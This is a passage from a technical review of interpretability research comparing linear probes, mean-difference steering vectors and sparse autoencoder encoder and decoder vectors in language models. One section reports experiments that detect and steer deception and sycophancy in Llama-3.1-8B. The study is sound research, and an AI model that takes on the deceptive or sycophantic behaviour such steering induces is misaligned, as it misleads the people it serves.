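The size of the push also matters here. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push to move the tested probe's output from its value for the average false statement to its value for the average true one. For the mean difference, that push is Δμ. For a probe with weights w, the push θ points along w and satisfies w·θ = w·Δμ, so its length is ‖Δμ‖cos(w, Δμ). The probe's push is therefore shorter than the mean-difference push unless w and Δμ are parallel.

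If only the component along Δμ affects the label, the cosine reduces the probe's effect twice. The probe's push is shorter than the mean difference's by a factor of the cosine, and its component along Δμ is smaller by the same factor again. A cosine of 0.56 would therefore give the probe 0.56², or 31%, of the mean difference's effect, which matches the 13B model's result in the first row. If the pushes had been the same length, the probe would have had 56% of the effect.

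A direction can also do well on this test without representing truth. Marks and Tegmark computed a mean difference between likely and unlikely continuations of nonfactual text. In the 13B model, it scored 0.70 at getting the model to label false statements as true, while the mean difference from a mixed set of "larger than" and "smaller than" statements scored only 0.26. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so pushing toward "likely" may be enough to change the label.

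### Steering at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker avoid the problem of unequal pushes by comparing directions at the same level of side effect. They test Δμ and 13 directions from the regularised family w_λ, which approaches Δμ as λ grows, on LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

They added each direction at six strengths and measured the KL divergence of the next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They then interpolated between strengths to estimate each direction's effect at a matched divergence, set to the value that Δμ caused at one modest strength. The matched divergences were between 0.001 and 0.003, about a hundredth of what Li and colleagues reported for their mean differences, although on different text.

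For truthfulness, the effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, the prompt is the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect is the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that classified best differed from the direction that steered best. AUROC peaked near λ = τ, but steering was strongest with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference, Δμ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ.

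Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness classified poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.60, yet it moved the answers about as much as Qwen's did and more than LLaMA's. A component of Δμ that varies widely among texts with the same label can greatly lower the AUROC without preventing the rest of the vector from steering.

The budget makes little difference to this result. When Sadeghi and Becker read the effects at a quarter of the budget and at up to four times it, the best steering direction was still at 3τ or beyond in every case.

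They then repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model, with a coarser set of directions. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best reading directions were. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. Their rule allows the two groups of directions to overlap, but in 55 of the 59 cases the groups didn't overlap. The 60 results share three models and two datasets, so they are far from independent.

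### The sentiment exception

For truthfulness, no direction clearly steered better than Δμ; the largest gain, in Qwen, was just under 10%. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered much better than Δμ. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on half of the held-out reviews and tested it on the other half, its effect was 27% to 56% larger. Even the directions with the highest AUROC steered about as well as Δμ.

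Differences between the texts used to compute the directions and those used for steering explain much of this exception. The sentiment directions came from activations at the last token of a passage of up to 120 words, while the steering prompts contained only a review's first 24 words and the unfinished sentence about the experience. The mean difference therefore described activations partway through or at the end of a review, but steering changed activations where the model was about to give a verdict.

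In a second experiment, Sadeghi and Becker computed the sentiment directions from the steering prompts themselves, at the token where steering begins. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that had appeared only in the steering prompts. The table gives the effects relative to that of Δμ.

| Concept and model | λ = τ, original texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Chosen direction, original texts | Chosen direction, matched texts |
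|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With matched texts, the advantage of an intermediate sentiment direction disappears in LLaMA and Gemma and shrinks in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also becomes much weaker. Shortening the texts may explain some of this, because it made sentiment slightly harder to detect, lowering AUROC by 0.014 to 0.025.

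Truthfulness in Gemma showed the opposite result. Without the instruction, Δμ's effect fell by two-thirds, and the direction at λ = τ steered 30% better than Δμ. The best steering directions were still closer to Δμ than the best reading directions were, so the general pattern held. But a researcher who tested only a probe and the mean difference on these texts could have concluded that probes steer better.

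The gap also narrowed in a test that scored generated answers. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 factual questions and steered it toward "I don't know" with directions that separated questions it sometimes answered correctly from questions it never did. On wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, the mean difference raised abstentions by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe raised them by 32, 28 and 18 points, and random directions with the same side effect raised them by 7, 9 and 1. In this test, cross-validation had picked probes at 3τ to 32τ, which were closer to the mean difference than most of the truthfulness probes.

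They also used each direction for the task it does best, flagging questions with the probe and steering along Δμ only on those. In all three models, this produced more abstentions on the inconsistent errors than steering on every question at a strength that lost as many correct answers. The difference was largest in Qwen, where abstentions rose by 25 points, compared with 12 when steering on every question.

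### Predicting the effect from the angle

Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple explanation for the shape of their steering curves. Suppose that only the component of a push along Δμ affects the behaviour. A push of strength a along w_λ then has an effect proportional to a·cos(w_λ, Δμ). If a_λ is the strength at which w_λ uses up the side-effect budget and a_Δμ is the same for the mean difference, then

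effect of w_λ / effect of Δμ ≈ (a_λ / a_Δμ) cos(w_λ, Δμ).

Near the probe end, the cosines were below 0.5, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along Δμ, which isn't enough to offset the low cosines. For truthfulness at λ = τ, the formula predicts 0.38 in LLaMA and 0.33 in Qwen, and the measured values were 0.21 and 0.25. At 10τ, the predictions of 0.74 and 0.79 matched the measured values almost exactly.

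The formula also shows how an intermediate direction can outperform Δμ even if only Δμ matters for the behaviour. If the intermediate direction disturbs neutral text less, the step along it can be longer within the same budget. For truthfulness in Qwen at 100τ, the predicted ratio was 1.11 and the measured ratio was 1.12.

Predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 across the 14 directions in the six cases. Both curves are smooth and mostly rise together, so these correlations are weaker evidence for the predictions than the close match in values for LLaMA and Qwen.

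For sentiment in the same two models, the formula underestimates the ratios. At 100τ it predicted 1.12 and 1.19, but the measured ratios were 1.29 and 1.51. Part of the push at right angles to Δμ must therefore have steered the models too.

In Gemma, the formula's predictions were too low for both concepts, probably because much of Δμ's length has no effect on the behaviour. For example, suppose Δμ is (1, 2) but the behaviour depends only on the first coordinate. The direction (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.45 with Δμ, so the formula predicts that it will have 45% of Δμ's effect at equal strength. Its actual effect is 2.2 times Δμ's, because most of Δμ's length is in the second coordinate.

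### Three behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio compared mean differences and logistic probes for deception, awareness of high stakes, and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some directions used only a text's last token, others averaged over its tokens, and an "attention" probe learned which tokens to weight most. They steered with the attention probe and the token-averaged versions of the mean difference and logistic probe.

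To measure steering, they showed the model a transcript without the behaviour, asked whether the assistant in it was, for example, being deceptive, and steered only the transcript's activations. An effect of 0 means the probability of "yes" relative to "no" didn't change, and an effect of 1 means it rose to its level for transcripts with the behaviour.

They report that the logistic probe detects the concept best and the mean difference steers best for deception and high stakes, but that the pattern reverses for sycophancy. On sycophantic answers to arithmetic questions, which were absent from the training data, the last-token mean difference was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.879. The attention probe's direction steered best, with an effect of 0.77 at coefficient 2, compared with 0.40 for the averaged mean difference.

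Those comparisons mix different ways of combining tokens, so the next table includes only directions that average over tokens. All four test sets differ from the training data, and the steering effects are for a coefficient of 0.5.

| Test set | AUROC, mean difference | AUROC, logistic probe | Steering, mean difference | Steering, logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, same answer under different instructions | 0.992 | 0.974 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
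| Deception, honest and deceptive role-play | 0.654 | 0.706 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.802 | 0.825 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

When the treatment of tokens is held fixed, sycophancy is no longer an exception. As with high stakes and the role-play set, the logistic probe detects the concept slightly better and the mean difference steers better. The differences in AUROC are small, and only the high-stakes difference clearly exceeds sampling error.

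Averaging over tokens suits high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread through the text, but not the sycophancy data, where sycophantic and candid replies are often identical until the final answer. The last-token mean difference therefore beat the token-averaged one by 0.08 AUROC on sycophancy.

Shared words alone would shorten the averaged mean difference without changing its direction. But every sycophantic reply follows a false claim by the user, while some candid replies follow a true one. The replies' opening words may therefore carry information about whether the user was right, which would change the direction. Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the last-token mean difference, so the attention probe may have performed best only because its strongest competitor wasn't tested.

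The attention probe's lead also depends on the steering strength. It pulled ahead only at strengths where the mean difference made the model's replies much less coherent. At coefficient 0.5, the two had similar effects on the arithmetic set, 0.25 for the attention probe and 0.22 for the mean difference. At coefficient 1, the mean difference had an effect of −0.92, and the coherence of the replies, as rated by another model, fell from 8.2 to 4.2 out of 10. At coefficient 2, coherence fell to 1.

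Bajwa and Poesio scaled their pushes by the same rule as Marks and Tegmark, which gives the probes shorter pushes than the mean difference. On the high-stakes conversations, the mean difference had an effect of 0.23 at coefficient 0.5, and the logistic probe had an effect of 0.32 at coefficient 2, both with a coherence of about 6.0. The attention probe's effect of 0.68 at coefficient 2 (coherence 6.2) was close to the mean difference's 0.72 at coefficient 1 (coherence 5.8). The coherence scores are rough, since each averages only 24 replies, but they give little reason to think that the mean difference steers better here at equal coherence. On the deception role-play, however, the logistic probe had an effect of only 0.04 even at coefficient 2.

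### When the model's judgement and behaviour disagree

The yes-or-no question measures how the model classifies someone else's transcript. To test how the model itself behaves, Bajwa and Poesio steered it at every token while it wrote replies, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the behaviour in those replies from 1 to 10.

On the high-stakes conversations, steering with the mean difference at coefficient 2 had a yes-or-no effect of 1.34, more than the full gap between the two kinds of transcript, but the rating of the model's own replies rose only from 1.7 to 2.4. The two measures agreed better on prompts like those used for training. There, the mean difference raised the rating from 4.1 to 7.5, and both probes raised it to about 5.3.

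Steering with the mean difference at coefficient 1 made the model less likely to call a transcript sycophantic, but it raised the sycophancy rating of the model's own replies from 1.0 to 9.4. Those replies were also much less coherent, and nobody had checked the ratings against human judgements.

The ranking of the directions can also change with how the effect is measured. On the deception role-play at coefficient 1, the mean difference had the largest yes-or-no effect, but the logistic probe raised the rated deception most, from 6.7 to 7.9, compared with 7.1 for the mean difference. With 24 replies per rating, this reversal could be due to chance. Even so, the evidence for steering deception with the mean difference comes from the yes-or-no question, just as Marks and Tegmark's evidence comes from the words "true" and "false".

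Such disagreements are unsurprising if classifying a transcript and writing a reply have different gradients.

### Layer, selection and concept

Steering at a poorly chosen layer can have little effect even when the concept is still easy to detect there. In LLaMA, Sadeghi and Becker detected truthfulness with an AUROC of 0.96 at layer 14 and 0.94 at layer 28, but the mean difference's effect on the answers fell from 0.33 to 0.01. The advantage of intermediate directions over the mean difference can also depend on the layer. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the best intermediate direction had no advantage at layer 14 and a 57% advantage at layer 18.

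However, the choice of layer is a poor explanation for their main result, because the optima for reading and steering differed at almost every depth. They also picked their main layers in advance, based only on depth.

Bajwa and Poesio used the mean difference to choose the layers for both detection and steering. For detection, they took the layer where its AUROC was highest on the training data. For steering, they took the five consecutive layers where it had the largest total effect. They therefore detected deception at layer 12, high stakes at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19, and steered deception at layers 11–15 and the other two concepts at layers 6–10. A logistic probe might have steered better at other layers, so its weak steering in this study may partly reflect how the layers were chosen.

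They fitted new directions at the steering layers, so the vectors they added for high stakes and sycophancy were not the ones whose AUROCs they reported. Their results therefore compare two methods of finding a direction and don't show how well the same vector both classifies and steers.

Li and colleagues' choice of attention heads can't explain their result. They chose the heads by probe accuracy, which probably favoured the probe direction if it favoured either.

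The choice of concept limits all of these studies. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with mean differences for 50 behaviours. A model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for how well they showed the intended behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and asking the model to show the trait scored 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and asking scored 89.1. The separation between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (r = −0.045).

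Bas and Novak didn't test probe directions, so we can't tell from their results whether the ranking of probes and mean differences varies across behaviours as much as the steering effects do. But because the effects vary so much, experiments on truthfulness, sentiment and a few others are weak evidence for a general rule about which steers better.

They also found that as the coefficient increased, the intended behaviour usually became stronger up to a moderate value and then weakened, while coherence fell throughout. The coefficient at which the behaviour peaked varied with the kind of behaviour. So at any single coefficient, one direction's effect may still be growing while another's is already weakening, as seems to have happened with sycophancy.

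### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The strongest result in these studies is that steering works best closer to the mean difference than reading does. That is a weaker claim than saying that the mean difference is the best vector to add, or that every probe steers badly. A comparison that could settle those questions would need to hold several things fixed:

- **Texts and tokens.** Both directions should come from the same activations, taken from the kind of prompt and the token position where the push will act.
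- **Layers.** Both should act at the same layers, and neither should choose them. Alternatively, each could use its own best layers, provided that the researcher picks them on separate data.
- **Side effect.** The researcher should sweep the strength and compare effects at equal side effects, not at equal coefficients or equal shifts in a probe's own score.
- **Behaviour.** Both should face the same test, which should include what the model writes if that is what the researcher wants to control.
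- **Tuning.** The probe's penalty and the strength of each push should get the same care, using questions that don't appear in the final test.

Measuring the side effect on neutral text alone may not be enough. Sadeghi and Becker also tried rotating activations toward a direction instead of adding it, with a rule that reduced the rotation for activations already pointing that way. Under this rule, intermediate directions in LLaMA and Qwen produced two to ten times as much rotation on the test prompts as on neutral sentences, while Δμ produced roughly equal amounts on both. Matching the budgets on neutral text therefore did not match the size of the interventions on the task. Measuring unrelated changes on the task prompts as well would reveal this mismatch.

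Random directions with the same side effect are a useful baseline because steering in almost any direction changes some answers. In the "I don't know" experiment, steering in random directions increased abstentions by up to 9 points.

Sadeghi and Becker come closest to meeting these conditions. However, they mostly measured probabilities rather than written answers, and they computed their probes from a formula, so the steering effect of a trained logistic probe would need to be tested separately.

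## Why a sparse autoencoder has two vectors per feature

Each feature in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder vector, used to compute how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, used to add the feature to the reconstruction. Training fits both at once, and they usually differ.

### What training asks of each vector

Entry i has an encoder vector eᵢ, a decoder vector dᵢ and a bias cᵢ. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained on a small language model, the strength of entry i is

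fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(h − b) + cᵢ),

where b is a learned centre for the activations and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rebuilt activation is

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ,

and training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h. The second penalises the total strength of the entries, which pushes most strengths to zero. On its own, this loss can be lowered without making the strengths any sparser, because halving every eᵢ and cᵢ while doubling every dᵢ leaves ĥ unchanged but halves the penalty. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder vector at 1. Some later SAEs instead multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

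Let r = h − ĥ be the error on one activation. A training step moves dᵢ in proportion to fᵢr, toward the part of h that the reconstruction missed while entry i was active. If we ignore the constraint on the length of the decoder vectors, these steps cancel out when the average of fᵢr is zero for every entry, which is also the condition for a least-squares regression of the activations on the strengths. The decoder vector dᵢ is therefore the average change in h for each unit of fᵢ, with the other strengths held fixed.

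The encoder vector affects the loss only by changing fᵢ. When the entry is active, a step of training moves eᵢ in proportion to

(2dᵢ·r − λ)(h − b).

Each training update adds to the encoder vector the activations on which the entry was too weak and subtracts those on which it was too strong. Training therefore fits the encoder vector much like a penalised logistic probe, except that the target is the strength the decoder needs rather than a human label. An entry that is inactive on every text gets no updates, and researchers call it dead.

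### Two overlapping entries

If all the decoder vectors were at right angles, each could also serve as its own reader. Suppose instead that there are two entries, with d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. Leaving out the centre and the biases, an activation is

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ = (f₁ + 0.6f₂, 0.8f₂).

Reading along d₁ gives f₁ + 0.6f₂, so the second entry interferes with the score for the first. A text with f₁ = 0 and f₂ = 1 would score 0.6 for the first entry, which it doesn't contain.

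Suppose two features have decoder vectors d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is f₁d₁ + f₂d₂. A vector recovers f₁ exactly if its dot product is 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂. The only such vector is e₁ = (1, −0.75), whose cosine with d₁ is 0.8. For f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1, the activation is (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with d₁ is 2.6, which includes 0.6 from the second feature, while its dot product with e₁ is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct value of f₁.

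As with the cat and happiness vectors earlier, the reader is a worse vector to add:

| Vector added | Change in f₁ | Change in f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ = (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| e₁ = (1, −0.75) | +1.56 | −0.94 |

If the second entry was inactive before e₁ was added, rebuilding the new activation from the two entries would require a negative f₂, which an SAE can't produce.

The encoder vector is a filter and the decoder vector is a pattern, in the terms used earlier for brain recordings. The covariance formula for recovering a pattern from its filter confirms this. If f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the covariance matrix of the activations is [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]. Multiplying it by the encoder vector (1, −0.75) gives (1, 0), which is the decoder vector d₁.

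When the strengths are correlated, the decoder vector differs from the pattern of a single score. With a covariance of 0.5 between f₁ and f₂, the same multiplication gives (1.3, 0.4), which is 17 degrees from d₁. A difference of means would tilt similarly, as it does with any confound. The decoder avoids this tilt because it fits all the entries together, but it can correct only for a confound that has its own entry.

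When decoder vectors have unit length, the cosine between dᵢ and its exact reader is the length of the part of dᵢ that is orthogonal to all the other decoder vectors, however many entries there are. Many small overlaps can therefore tilt the reader away from dᵢ as much as one large overlap. If d₁ had a cosine of 0.1 with each of 36 mutually orthogonal decoder vectors, its cosine with its exact reader would again be √(1 − 0.36), or 0.8.

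The best encoder vector also depends on how often the entries interfere. Suppose that f₂ has variance v and that the activation contains random noise with variance σ² in every direction. The direction that best separates f₁ from everything else is then

d₁ − 0.6 (v / (v + σ²)) d₂.

With no noise, this is the exact reader. When v equals σ², the best reader's cosine with d₁ rises from 0.8 to 0.96. If the second entry is so rarely active that v is close to zero, the best reader is close to d₁, even though the overlap between the decoder vectors hasn't changed.

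### More entries than dimensions

SAEs usually have several times as many entries as the activation has dimensions. An exact reader of one feature must be orthogonal to the vectors of all the other entries, and with that many entries, usually no nonzero vector is. If we add a third entry, d₃ = (0.6, −0.8), to the example, no nonzero vector is orthogonal to both d₂ and d₃, so f₁ has no exact linear reader. The old reader, (1, −0.75), gives d₃ a score of 1.2, which is higher than its score for d₁.

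Sparsity makes the problem solvable. Suppose only one entry is active at a time, always with strength 1. An encoder vector of (2.5, 0) with a bias of −1.5 then gives 1 for d₁ and 0 for both d₂ and d₃. The bias cancels the interference, and the encoder vector's extra length makes up for what the bias subtracts from the correct score.

The encoder makes errors when these assumptions fail. If the first entry has strength 0.5, its score before the ReLU is −0.25 and the encoder misses it. If the second has strength 2, the encoder outputs 1.5 for the first. If the second and third are both active with strength 1, the activation is (1.2, 0), which is also 1.2d₁, so no method can tell the two cases apart from the activation alone. The penalty is lower for the explanation with one entry, because its total strength is 1.2 instead of 2.

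Finding the sparsest set of dictionary entries that explains an activation is a hard computational problem, and the encoder has to approximate the answer in one step. Bricken and colleagues accepted this limit partly because a more powerful algorithm might recover information that the language model's own layers, which are about as simple as the encoder, can't access.

In practice each overlap is small, but there are many of them. Jedryszek and Crook (*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, 2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 entries, 40 of them active at a time, on 512-dimensional activations from the small model Pythia-70M. The average absolute cosine between decoder vectors was 0.043, compared with 0.035 for random vectors. If the active entries had equal strengths and their overlaps had random signs, the other 39 would typically shift a score read along dᵢ by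 about a third of one entry's strength.

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compares the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder vectors with a bound from geometry. A classical result guarantees that a dictionary of m vectors in n dimensions exists in which this cosine stays below about √(20 ln m / n). For 65,536 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.23. Published SAEs often exceed it, which the paper treats as a sign that they are unreliable. But the result shows only that such a dictionary is possible. If a model represents two similar concepts with similar vectors, an accurate dictionary should contain both, and a single close pair is enough to exceed the bound.

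### Tied and untied weights

Early SAEs for language models had only one vector per entry. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tied the weights, meaning they also used the decoder vector as the encoder vector. They did this because they expected the directions that detect and define a feature to be the same or very similar, and because sharing one vector halves the memory needed and removes any doubt about which vector to interpret. They reported no loss of performance on the residual stream, but some loss on the activations inside MLP layers, the blocks of artificial neurons that alternate with attention.

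Bricken and colleagues, who worked on MLP activations, let the two vectors differ. They found that entries with similar decoder vectors had encoder vectors that tilted further apart. For example, three entries for different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as text, have nearly the same decoder vector, and their tilted encoder vectors help to tell them apart. This is how e₁ behaves in the two-entry example. Bricken and colleagues reported the tilt as an observation and did not carefully compare tied and untied training.

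In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported a replication on the MLP layer of another one-layer model. The median cosine similarity between an entry's encoder and decoder vectors was 0.5. Nanda proposed that the encoder learns the best direction for detecting a feature with little interference, while the decoder approximates the feature's direction regardless of interference.

A low cosine doesn't prove that explanation, because an SAE can also create the overlap that its encoder then has to cancel. Suppose a model represents "about an animal" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a cat. Texts about cats have the activation (1, 1), and texts about other animals have (1, 0). An accurate dictionary, with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), needs a total strength of 2 for a cat. But an SAE can lower this to 1.41 by using (1, 0) for animals other than cats and (0.71, 0.71)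 for cats. The first entry's encoder vector becomes (1, −1), so that the entry is inactive for cats. The cosine between this encoder vector and the entry's decoder vector is 0.71.

Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific entry has absorbed part of the general one. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly. In the second, each encoder vector measures exactly how much of its decoder vector is present, so we can't tell from the angle between the two that the overlap between entries came from the sparsity penalty and not from the model. Tying the encoder and decoder vectors together would make absorption harder, since an animal entry with the encoder vector (1, 0) would still respond to cats.

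In an early forum discussion, *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, researchers debated whether untied weights help by making the SAE more expressive or do harm by encouraging it to exploit the nonlinearity. One participant pointed out that more expressive isn't always better. Anthropic had tried dictionaries based on FISTA, an iterative algorithm that can reconstruct activations more accurately at the same sparsity, and they had worked less well than SAEs.

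### What later designs do

Most later SAEs are a compromise between using one vector per feature and learning two independently. According to Jedryszek and Crook, common practice is to copy the encoder vectors into the decoder at the start of training, keep the decoder vectors at length 1, and otherwise let the two sets change separately. Each feature therefore starts with the same direction for detecting and writing, and the two directions diverge only if this lowers the loss.

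Newer designs also change how the encoder handles interference. JumpReLU, which the Gemma Scope SAEs use, leaves a score unchanged if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. In the three-entry example, reading along d₁ with a threshold of 0.8 gives the correct score for any single entry of strength 1, and the encoder vector no longer needs extra length to make up for a bias. TopK keeps only the k highest scores. With k = 1 and one active entry, reading along the decoder vectors picks the right entry at any strength, because a unit vector has its highest dot product with itself.

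A TopK autoencoder still needs a tilt when several entries are active. If f₁ and f₂ are both 1, reading along the decoder vectors with k = 2 picks the right two entries but gives each a strength of 1.6. The rebuilt activation is then 60% too long.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, restrict the two vectors without making them equal. They require eᵢ·dᵢ = 1 for every entry by setting

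eᵢ = aᵢ + ((1 − aᵢ·dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²) dᵢ,

where training can choose aᵢ freely. This fixes the component of the encoder vector along dᵢ but allows any tilt at right angles to it. The exact reader in the two-entry example meets the condition, since (1, −0.75)·(1, 0) = 1, although its cosine with d₁ is 0.8.

They were motivated by SAEs trained without the restriction on versions of Pythia, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, in which the values of eᵢ·dᵢ formed two clusters. Entries with values near 1 were more likely to reappear in a second SAE (r = 0.65) and somewhat easier to interpret (r = 0.32). They believe that entries with values near or below zero are artefacts of training. An average of eᵢ·dᵢ over a whole SAE can therefore mix useful entries whose two vectors differ moderately in direction with useless entries whose two vectors are unrelated.

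Aligned training improved reconstruction and cut dead entries from about 20% to almost none in small dictionaries. Full tying also reduced dead entries but made reconstruction worse. These tests used the residual stream, where Cunningham and colleagues had seen no loss from tying. Dictionary size may explain the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues' main comparison used twice as many entries as dimensions, while Brzozowski and Chung compared tied and aligned SAEs with 7 to 21 times as many.

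Brzozowski and Chung derive the condition eᵢ·dᵢ = 1 for a single entry with no bias. It doesn't hold in general, since the three-entry example with a bias needed a dot product of 2.5. Absorption can also occur when the condition holds, as it does for both entries in the cat example.

### Measured angles

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) measured the cosine between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors in two published sets of residual-stream SAEs. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, the average was about 0.8 in most layers, an angle of 37 degrees, and fell to about 0.55 in early layers, or 57 degrees. In the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, the average was well below Gemma's throughout the model.

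We can't use the average of 0.8 to work out how much interference there is in the model's own representations. Exact readers would have that average if each decoder vector overlapped with 36 others in the way described above, but the SAEs have no exact readers, and absorption and useless entries also affect the average.

It is also unclear how much of the gap between Gemma and Llama comes from the models. The Llama SAEs had 32,768 entries and the Gemma SAEs 16,384, and different teams trained them with different methods. Such choices can change the cosines substantially. When Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on weight size, TopK SAEs developed a cluster of entries with high cosines, while most other entries stopped activating. The same kind of penalty lowered the cosines in BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active entries across many activations.

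### Input tokens and output tokens

Liu and Deng also used the model's vocabulary to interpret the two vectors separately. To see which tokens would activate an entry, they took the dot product of its encoder vector with every token's input embedding, which is the token's initial vector in the model. To see which tokens the entry would promote, they passed its decoder vector through the model's final normalisation and output embedding, which turn the final activation into a score for each possible next token.

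Liu and Deng counted a vector as matching a coherent set of tokens if its top tokens were similar in both spelling and embedding, and if a few tokens scored much higher than the rest. One such vector in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration" and "ice". The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but the trends across layers changed little when Liu and Deng varied them moderately.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a large share of encoder vectors matched input tokens in the first layers, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Almost no decoder vectors matched output tokens in the early layers, but more than half did in the last layer. Features therefore tend to detect the current token in early layers and help predict the next one in late layers.

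Gemma 2 showed no such split. Both measures were high in early layers, low in the middle and high again near the end, and in Gemma-2-9B each averaged about 25%. This is probably because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings. Researchers also call these embeddings tied, but this is unrelated to whether the SAE's weights are tied.

Suppose the token "ice" has the input embedding (1, 0), and an early entry has (1, 0) as both its encoder and its decoder vector. In a model like Gemma, "ice" also has the output embedding (1, 0), so the entry appears both to detect "ice" and to predict it. In a model like Llama, the output embedding might be (0, 1). The encoder vector would still match the input embedding of "ice", but the decoder vector would no longer match its output embedding.

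The two vectors in this example are identical, so the split in Llama doesn't by itself show that encoder and decoder vectors differ. Liu and Deng's comparison changes the SAE vector and the embedding at the same time. Comparing both vectors with both embeddings would show how much of the split comes from the choice of vector and how much from the choice of embedding. The low cosines are more direct evidence that the vectors differ.

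Liu and Deng tested the decoder's matches by removing single entries from the activation and measuring the change in the score of the token each entry was supposed to promote. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, the median change was 1.36, compared with 0.04 for entries of similar length without a coherent set of tokens. At layer 40 the changes were 7.13 and 0.03. So even Gemma's early decoder vectors affect the matching output tokens. This makes sense with tied embeddings, because anything written along a token's input embedding can travel up the residual stream and raise the same token's output score. Removing an entry tests only what its decoder vector adds, so these experiments don't test whether the encoder vectors respond to the right inputs.

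### Learning pairs without reconstruction

A reading vector and a writing vector can also be learned without rebuilding activations. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) do this for each concept in an image network. Their terms reverse the SAE convention. Their encoding direction writes a concept into the activation, like an SAE's decoder vector, and their decoding direction reads the concept, like an SAE's encoder vector.

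One method for finding read and write vectors in an image model is based on the assumption that the activation for each image patch is a sum of concept vectors, unrelated "distractor" vectors and a constant. The method groups the patches by direction so that each patch belongs to only a few groups, then fits a linear classifier to each group. The classifier's weights are the read vector. The write vectors are found by building on the formula that recovers a pattern from the covariance between the activations and a filter's scores. Both sets are learned together, with a constraint that links the two vectors in each pair.

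The method also uses the layers after the activation, which an ordinary SAE does not use. It changes the activations to make the concept classifiers uncertain, and favours directions for which this also makes the network's prediction uncertain. This directs the search toward concepts that influence the output.

On synthetic data, the method recovered the true pairs. In real image networks, its concepts were often easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation.

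Doumanoglou and colleagues use the pairs to calculate how much each concept in each patch contributes to a prediction. The read vector measures how much of the concept is present, the write vector shows how the concept affects the class score, and the contribution is the product of the two. In the two-entry example, the activation (2.6, 0.8) has f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1. If the class score is the sum of the coordinates, it is 3.4. With the correct pairs, the contributions are 2 × 1 = 2 for the first entry and 1 × 1.4 = 1.4 for the second, totaling 3.4. Using the decoder vectors for both reading and writing gives 2.6 and 3.08, totaling 5.68. Using the exact readers for both gives 0.5 and 1.25, totaling 1.75.

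## Dictionary vectors compared with probes and steering vectors

An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, so a researcher who wants a sycophancy vector has to look for a matching entry. If that entry steers poorly, its decoder vector may be the wrong kind to add, or the researcher may have picked the wrong entry. Comparing a single entry with a mean-difference vector can't separate these two explanations.

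### Finding an entry for a concept

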